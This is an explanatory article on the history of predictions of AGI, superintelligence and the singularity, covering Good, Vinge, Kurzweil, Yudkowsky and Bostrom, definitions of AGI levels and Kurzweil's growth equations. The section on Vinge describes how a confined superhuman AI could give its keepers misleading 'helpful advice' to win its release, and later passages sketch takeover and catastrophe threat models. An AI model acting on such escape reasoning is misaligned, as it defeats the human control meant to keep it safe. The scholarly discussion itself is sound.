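# Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and the expectation of utopia or catastrophe

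## What was predicted, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Since the late 1950s, some mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have predicted that such a system would lead to machines far more intelligent than any person, and that the change would leave humanity either enormously better off or ruined. Five names recur: I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking; Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

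Readers often take what these people wrote as a single prediction. It is easier to handle as four:

1. Machines reach general human ability.
2. Those machines, or their successors, soon far exceed it.
3. The change gives great power to whoever, or whatever, leads it.
4. The outcome for humanity is extremely good or extremely bad.

The five authors did not all hold every one of these, and they disagreed a good deal about pace.

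### The vocabulary

Bostrom uses *superintelligence* to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and Brundage (2015) defines it in much the same way in a review of Bostrom's book. Some recent writers set a higher threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, compares a superintelligence with large organizations of humans, which can already do far more than any one member.

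*Intelligence explosion* is Good's term for a process in which machines design successively better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. *Takeoff* is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *AI Takeoff* counts anything from minutes to months as a "hard" takeoff, so a three-month takeoff is hard by the wiki's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

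The term with the least settled meaning is *singularity*, a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. The word comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function has no defined value (division by zero, for instance), and from physics, where it refers to the center of a black hole. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of these debates, cites a count of nine overlapping theories of the technological singularity. Some writers mean an intelligence explosion, others a merger of people with machines, and others a point past which nobody can predict anything. Genewein and colleagues point out that only hyperbolic growth produces a singularity in the mathematical sense. In that kind of growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity itself, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.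 Most people who use the word mean only that change would be very fast.

### From von Neumann's conversation to Good's machine

The word "singularity" entered this subject through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. It mentions a conversation between the two men about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, in his own words, and did not say which of them had said what. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. The idea was not entirely new. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law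 of Acceleration" and later extended the law to thought itself.

Vinge and Kurzweil later read Ulam's sentence differently, and their readings already contain much of the later disagreement between their versions of the singularity. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind and so missed the point, which for Vinge was the creation of something smarter than human beings. Kurzweil found the two ideas he wanted, that progress is exponential and that exponential growth starts almost unnoticed and then turns explosive.

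*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958, makes nearly the whole claim in two paragraphs near the end. Good predicted that once someone had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He wrote that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it would be important to give them the aim of serving human beings. He expected the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many to be very short. He therefore favored simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

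Good (1962) took up the question of power three years later in a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge into one. He called this a possible route to world government. He was partly joking, but his worry about rival machines was serious.

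The most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, a process he named the intelligence explosion. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought such a machine dangerous, but he also saw danger in going without one. He began the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building it early, though according to a book extract in Gizmodo, people almost always leave that sentence out when they quote him.

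### Vinge's singularity

In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He followed this with a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which his bibliography lists as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the center of a black hole, since no one outside can see what lies there. He thought science-fiction writers had already run into this difficulty, because an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

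Vinge (1993) made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. It named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; the link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident that one would succeed. His singularity does not strictly need a machine of human-level ability, since a person with a good enough interface to a computer could also bring it about. He called this path intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier than building a mind from nothing.

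Vinge based his case for speed on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. Humans can run experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals. They would also create still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. He wrote of an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps in the blink of an eye. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterward. He did not wish for so fast a change. The wiki entry on *AI Takeoff* lists him among those who thought a soft takeoff preferable, and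 in the essay he admitted that he would be more comfortable a thousand years away from these events than twenty.

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, no one could stop it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. Fisher and Severini note that this appeal to competition was new in 1993; ten years earlier, Vinge had relied on the technology alone.

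Vinge did not expect confinement to work either. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman systems behind rules or physical barriers and using only their outputs. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. This was the milder case, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, where the mind is human-like but runs faster. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, just as a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. Vinge also argued that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would then favor the rivals.

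Vinge is harder to classify as an optimist or a pessimist than his reputation suggests. He considered physical extinction possible, but did not think it the most frightening outcome. Minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but signal processing. He also described a golden age with near-immortality, but saw problems with it. A mind that never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that did grow might feel little sympathy for the person it had been. He concluded that the old framework of good and evil, which assumes separate, lasting selves, would not fit an era in which minds can merge and copy parts of themselves.

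Vinge allowed that the runaway might not happen. If brains turn out to compute far more than people supposed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds are right, hardware progress would level off early in the 2000s. He thought people would probably see that world as a golden age too, even though progress had ended.

### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Kurzweil popularized the word "Singularity" and changed its meaning. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and two later books, he based his case on the "law of accelerating returns", his thesis that technology as a whole grows exponentially because each technology helps to build the next. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the Singularity as a period of very rapid and deep change that culminates in a merger of human thought with technology, after which no line divides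 the two. In his account, the growth curve becomes so steep that it looks vertical, but growth rates stay finite, and the change seems like a rupture from the perspective of people who have not enhanced themselves.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept this picture and added detail. Layers of virtual neurons in the cloud would extend the brain, and people would improve their own cognition quickly enough to adapt as the change happened. The book's jacket puts human-level AI, superintelligence and the merger in successive decades. Kurzweil had used more abrupt wording in a 2006 article, which coupled the merger with a "sudden explosion in machine intelligence". He also called the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian", though the future he describes, in which people live as long as they want and have power over their own fates, is among the most favorable forecasts.

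In the 2000s, Yudkowsky returned to Good's machine and gave the clearest account of a sudden jump in capability. He debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an abrupt, local takeoff. Yudkowsky held that a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does the research that makes it more capable and so becomes better at that research. Hanson expected progress to stay spread over many projects. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would depend almost entirely on the goals of the system that made the jump, and he used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose goals are good for people.

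Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this line of thought into a book-length argument for academic readers and policymakers. The argument did not depend on a law of history, and the book's first chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, distances it from the older vocabulary by disclaiming any interest in "exponential growth" or in the "miscellaneous notions" gathered under the heading of the singularity. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out the core argument that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. A separate premise is that the new system would have the means to control any resources on Earth.

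Bostrom thought a fast takeoff likely enough to plan for, and planning has to come beforehand, since a passage lasting days leaves no time to correct mistakes. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compared humanity's position to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, with the difference that humans "get to make the first move". He was also the most guarded of the five about whether any of this would happen. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge and Kurzweil, whom they read as treating the transformation as inevitable, with Bostrom, who in 2009 made it depend on two conditions: that technological trends continue, and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both likely and neither certain. (Vinge's own inevitability, as his exit shows, was conditional too.)

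| Author | Human-level machines | Far beyond human level | Power to the leader | Extreme outcome | Pace after human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | More probable than not | Yes, by machines designing machines | Raised it; wanted one machine under the United Nations | Yes, utopia or extermination | Very short transition |
| Vinge | Yes, if possible at all; one route among several | Yes | Yes, to the new intelligences | Yes, though good and evil may not apply | Possibly a sudden jump, in days or months |
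| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes, with people merging into it | No single leader | Very good on the whole | Steep but continuous, over decades |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, by self-improvement | Yes, to one project or system | Yes, depending on the system's goals | Possibly a sudden jump |
| Bostrom | Likely | A serious possibility | Yes | Yes, with catastrophe a plausible default | Fast enough, with enough likelihood, to plan for |

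### Why the steps come apart

Each of the four claims describes what happens if the ones before it hold, but each rests on different reasons. Whether machines reach human ability depends on engineering and on what minds are. Whether they then go far beyond it depends on how much a more capable machine speeds up the next round of research. Power concentrates only if the leader gets far ahead of everyone else, which would not happen if many groups shared a rapid advance. The outcome depends on what the systems aim at and on how people and institutions respond. So if a predicted date for human-level AI passes without it, that counts against the date but not against the claim that a machine at that level would soon design a better one. Similarly, a measured speed-up of AI research inside the laboratories would not show that one laboratory will dominate the rest. Society could also change greatly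 without superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a "Cognitive Industrialization" in which the abilities of today's models become cheap enough for almost anyone to use, with large effects on work and politics, even if the best models never improve much further. Fisher and Severini observe that whether AI will transform society at all comes logically before whether the transformation will help or harm, although public debate tends to skip to the second question.

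## Whether human-level AI is a single event

The first of the four claims, that machines reach general human ability, seems to describe an event on a particular day, and Bostrom's categories of fast and slow takeoff measure time from that day. Whether anyone could identify the day depends on what counts as human ability and on whether machines acquire the many abilities involved at about the same time.

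### Competing definitions

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for a person in almost any industrial or military operation. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the phrase independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

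Later definitions disagree about how good the machine has to be. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "human-level machine intelligence" to mean a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, an AGI has to operate largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which comes close to what Bostrom calls superintelligence. Under the stricter definitions AGI is still to come, but in 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's chatbots were already AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn a task from a few examples.

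*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. A general system's level is the minimum performance it achieves on most cognitive tasks, so it may be far better at some of them.

| Level | Minimum performance on most cognitive tasks | Earlier definition that fits |
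|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | None named |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled" here means that a model's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The ladder requires the ability to learn new skills but not to perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues did not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high and probably short of 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also offered no benchmark, so there is no agreed way to tell when a system has reached a given level. According to *Defining AI Agents*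 (2026), a survey of such criteria, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the ladder grades performance finely but treats generality as yes-or-no, and they proposed five degrees of generality based on the breadth of tasks an agent masters. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), notes that the systems of about 2024 still counted only as Emerging on the original ladder.

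Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the Competent level, although that level is defined by the median of skilled adults, which is a higher bar than the median of everyone. Their standard for "ASI", artificial superintelligence, is much more demanding than the top of the ladder, because the system has to beat large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. In their example, tens of thousands of experts work on a single problem for ten years, and the system must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. The distance from AGI to ASI is far greater by this standard than on the ladder, so the same progress could count as a fast takeoff under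 one definition and a slow one under the other.

Burnell and colleagues replace the single rating with a profile. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). The system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take tests of each faculty, and the profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each. Much of this is still a plan, since good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

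A person who scored above the median on all ten faculties would be unusual. If the faculties varied independently, about one adult in a thousand would do so. They are positively correlated, so the true share is larger, but still well below half. A machine that only just reached human level on all ten would be average at its weakest abilities and better at the rest, unlike an average person. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are. On this view, AI reaches human level when it gains the last few abilities it lacks.

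### The Legg-Hutter measure

Genewein and colleagues think they can do without exact thresholds, and they justify this with a formal measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's co-authors, published in 2007. It defines an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a world with its own rules and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

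The formula does not refer to human beings. An agent that gets slightly better at anything gets a slightly higher score, and a person's score would be one number on the scale, with nothing to distinguish it from nearby scores. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, achieves the highest possible score. But no algorithm can run AIXI or compute K(μ) for every environment. Because nobody can calculate the score of a person or a language model, the measure serves as an argument about what kind of thing intelligence is.

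The measure makes it hard to claim that human level is a natural boundary, but it gives much less support to the idea that every mind has one meaningful place on a single scale. Any weighted average produces a single number, even when the things averaged have little to do with each other. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with similar scores may be good at largely different tasks, and that a real system's abilities may be uneven by human standards even if the ideal score rises smoothly with computing power. The measure also relies on the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, so a change of language could in practice affect which agents score higher.

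### Why progress might not stop at human level

If nothing marks the human point on the scale, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop there. Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that people tend to put the "village idiot" at one end of the range of intelligence and Einstein at the other because they mostly compare humans with humans. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two men are almost at the same point, since their brains are nearly the same. An AI that improved at a steady pace would then seem unimpressive for years and pass through the human range quickly.

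The time AI takes to progress from weak to top human performance has varied by field. Chess programs played like weak club players by the late 1960s, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, about thirty years later. Progress in mathematics has been much faster. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the mathematical ability of the leading chatbots at the Emerging level, and three years later AI systems were settling well-known open problems.

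A second reason to expect no stop is that software has advantages that a brain lacks, and most of them grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues list six:

- A model can take in several books in seconds.
- More computing power speeds up its internal processing.
- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's.
- It can move to better hardware.
- Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned so far.
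- Identical copies can pool their experience, even by exchanging the raw adjustments that learning makes to the network.

Copying matters most to whether human-level AI is a single event. Training another human researcher takes years, but an operator who moves computers over from other work might be able to run twenty times as many copies of an artificial one within hours. So even if each system stayed at median human ability, there could soon be millions of them, running fast and sharing what they learn. Genewein and colleagues think a large enough group would exceed human capabilities, at least in quantity of work. They do not know how the group's ability would grow with its size, or for which kinds of problem adding more systems helps.

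They call it implausible that progress would stall exactly at human level, because several separate obstacles would all have to prove insurmountable. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence.

Human level might still be special because current models learn mainly from human writing, which uses concepts that humans have already formed. The picture of the train leaves this out. Alexander Lerchner, another co-author, argues that such systems may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts from raw observation, a limit the report calls the abstraction barrier. The report gives the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or any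 concept of universal gravitation. If Lerchner is right, individual models could level off near the abilities of the people they learned from, and any further gains would have to come from running models faster or running more of them. Proofs of open theorems don't settle the question, because a proof can be new and still use only existing concepts.

### Objections to a single scale

People who describe AI as "far beyond human level" assume that minds can be ranked. Müller (2020) observes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Kurzweil and Bostrom both seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional and the set of intelligent agents as "well-ordered" in the mathematical sense, though neither discusses intelligence at any length. On that view, for any two agents, one is at least as intelligent as the other. But if one system proves theorems better and another negotiates better, there may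 be no fact about which is more intelligent, and no single moment at which machines overtake people. The criticism is slightly unfair to Bostrom, who distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from numbers and from better-quality thought, but his account of takeoff still measures a system's progress against a single human baseline.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects the idea of general intelligence. Crivello quotes his case at length in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* in order to answer it. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. A scientist who makes a breakthrough relies on notation, computers, colleagues and centuries of earlier work. Chollet thinks this environment, not the power of individual brains, currently limits problem-solving, so a better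 brain alone would achieve little.

Crivello, who disclaims any expertise in AI, replies that the environment cannot explain who makes the discoveries. Many physicists had more time and more colleagues than Einstein did at the Swiss patent office, and they did not find special relativity. He adds that AI differs from a gifted human because people can make a million copies of it. The Einstein example is weaker than it looks because Einstein could draw on the physics of the previous century, which is Chollet's point. The remark about copies is a stronger objection. An AI system can use the same libraries, software and colleagues that a scientist uses, so the dependence of intelligence on its surroundings does not by itself keep machines at human level.

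Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take the social view further. They think it is unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already collective. A Sumerian scribe did not understand what his grain accounts did for the wider economy, and the system as a whole was functionally more intelligent than he was. They find something similar in current AI models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning reads like an argument between several viewpoints. The models began to reason this way without being trained to do so, when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. The researchers deliberately strengthened the conversational pattern and found that it accounted for part of the models' accuracy on hard problems. Evans and colleagues conclude that intelligence will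 grow like a city, out of billions of people and AI agents working together, and that the idea of one mind raising itself to godlike power is almost certainly wrong.

Their evidence counts against the idea of superintelligence as a single isolated mind, but much less against superintelligence in general. A million copies of one model, working as a single organization for one company, would also be a society, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a superintelligence to take that form.

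Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept most of this, because their argument does not require a ranking of all minds. Good's original reasoning used only one ability, designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers generalized the point in *The Singularity* (2010). His version needs only some capacity that makes systems better at creating systems with still more of it, as long as other abilities people care about rise along with it. Genewein and colleagues describe the most plausible candidate, AI research. They add that AGI systems would not need to be better at it than humans, since large numbers and high speed could be enough to accelerate the work.

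This reply supports a narrower conclusion, that a runaway in research ability would produce systems that are extremely good at making AI. Whether those systems would also be good at persuasion, strategy or manufacturing depends on Chalmers's second condition. The claims about power and extreme outcomes rely on abilities of that kind. AI research itself also takes several skills, including mathematics, programming and judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing.

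### The uneven abilities of late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were very strong at mathematics and programming. The recent achievements listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Most professional mathematicians never settle a question as prominent as either of these. The list also includes the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

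AI has done less well at work that takes many steps. Genewein and colleagues report that current models still struggle with robust planning, keeping track of very large amounts of text, and making decisions in interactive environments, where each action changes the situation they face next. A research project requires this kind of planning and decision-making, so a model that can prove a famous conjecture may still be unable to run a research program without help.

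Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of frequent error, which good average performance can hide from the user. It cites a field experiment in which AI assistance improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces the unevenness to training data. Text and images record what people produced but little of the thinking behind it, so models acquire some human abilities poorly. This explanation fits the contrast between proofs and planning, but a difference in feedback fits it too. Software can check a formal proof at once, which gives a model a clear signal to learn from, while the results of a long plan may take months to emerge.

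Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this unevenness is a basic property of AI or a result of comparing it with humans, whose abilities would look very uneven next to a pocket calculator's. In either case, forecasters face the problem that a model can do work almost no human can do and still fail to qualify as AGI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, once proposed five tasks as a test of AGI. One was to turn ordinary written proofs into symbolic form, which AI systems now do in bulk. Another was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a capable robot. Genewein and colleagues also find current models weak at continual learning, meaning that they do not keep acquiring skills after training as a person does, and Morris and colleagues made learning new skills a condition of generality.

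The order in which AI gains abilities may matter more than the date by which it has them all. Morris and colleagues warn, for example, that a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering and weak ethical reasoning might be dangerous. Such a system could appear well before AGI, so a policy that took effect only once AGI arrived would come too late.

Genewein and colleagues also doubt that there will be one decisive event, mainly because of what may happen after AGI arrives. If progress keeps accelerating beyond human level, they write, the future might be better described as a series of transformative changes than as a single step change, as AI brings breakthroughs in one field of science and technology after another. They do not rule out an intelligence explosion, which could make the passage from AGI to superintelligence quite rapid. Such an explosion could happen even if progress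 is uneven, since AI could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development while still lagging behind people at other things.

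## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's route to superhuman intelligence does not need an AI that can do AI research. He started from the whole history of technology, in which people have always used one generation of tools to build the next, and treated machine intelligence as a later stretch of a curve that was already rising. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, put the doubling time of the overall rate of progress at about ten years. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (He seems to have credited each decade with the rate it reaches at its end. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total comes to about 15,000.)

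### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil agreed with his critics that no single technology grows exponentially for long. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly while the method is new, then quickly, then hardly at all once the method reaches its limits. He expected Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to end this way. He thought that by 2019 the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide and could not shrink further.

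According to Kurzweil's law, as progress with one method levels off, engineers move to another, which begins its own S-curve from the level the last one reached. In an exchange on the website Edge, he called the result a cascade of S-curves and credited innovation with turning them into a continuing exponential.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Performance per dollar kept rising through all four changes of method. By his figures it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, so the growth rate was increasing. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes,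 to be the sixth method.

Four successful handovers are decent evidence about computing, but Kurzweil held that exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process, biological or technological, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He supported this with similar curves for computer memory, communications, DNA sequencing and miniaturization. These are mostly information technologies, and a commenter on LessWrong's *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* suspected that without Moore's law and its consequences, the rest of technology would look nothing like an exponential. The claim is hard to test, partly because there is no agreed unit of progress. The physicist Jonathan Huebner, whom John Horgan mentions in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

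### The equations

For computing, Kurzweil wrote the law as a small mathematical model. The notation is tidier in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. V is the power of computers per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build them, and t is time. He made two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes the rate at which people gain knowledge proportional to computing power, since engineers use computers to design computers. Substituting the first into the second gives

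dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, both double about every two years.

This produces a constant doubling time, and Kurzweil's data showed a shrinking one. He therefore added N, the resources that people spend on computing, and assumed that N also grows exponentially:

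N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The final formula in the 2001 essay contains an error. It raises one exponential to a power proportional to time, which gives an exponential of t², so the growth rate rises linearly. The 2005 appendix has the correct form.

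In the model, c₂ is a constant, so a calculation performed in 2040 adds as much to knowledge as one performed in 1940. If discoveries get harder to make, c₂ falls over time. Fisher and Severini cite an economic estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, with Moore's law as a leading example. The acceleration comes entirely from N, and without rising expenditure the model gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil argued that N grows because people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, but in the equations this growth is simply assumed.

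Neither version reaches infinity. Kurzweil considered equations that do, such as dW/dt = W², but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that he preferred a growth rate proportional to A log A, where A is the level of technology, for the same reason. This also gives a double exponential. Kurzweil thought hyperbolic growth unlikely, although Genewein and colleagues write that its possibility led him to devote two books to the singularity. In a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he compared the singularity to the boundary around a black hole, not to a point of infinity.

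### From computing per dollar to 2029 and 2045

To get dates, Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000 and 10¹⁶ for 2023. To get a comparable figure for the brain, Kurzweil in 2001 multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, his estimate for reproducing the function of each brain region. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

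| Computing power | Cost | Kurzweil's date |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | One cent | 2037 |
| Ten billion human brains | $1,000 | 2049 |
| Ten billion human brains | One cent | 2059 |

Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move his predicted dates by relatively few years. His formula supports this. With the thousandfold higher estimate, $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in about 2031 instead of 2023. The delay is this short only if computing keeps getting cheaper as fast as he projected.

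Kurzweil put human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by then people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. The billion can be roughly reconstructed from his figures. In 2005 the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing. At his projected prices for the late 2040s, that sum would buy about 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times his estimate for all human brains combined. Kurzweil picked a quantity that seemed large enough to count as a rupture and read the approximate date off his curve, which does not change in 2045.

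### The software and the complexity brake

These calculations concern hardware, which Kurzweil called a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, so he also had to assume that the software would arrive at about the same time. He saw two main ways of getting it. Engineers could train large neural networks and have them read the world's literature, which he expected computers to be able to do by the 2010s. They could also copy the design of the brain, which he considered the most compelling approach. He predicted that by 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from inside. He argued that brain scanners were also improving exponentially, so the law would lead to the software as well as the hardware.

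Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this assumption in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review* called "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, but Allen and Greaves expected the opposite because of a "complexity brake". The more researchers learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge and the more elaborate theories they need to make further progress. In Kurzweil's equations this would again appear as a falling c₂.

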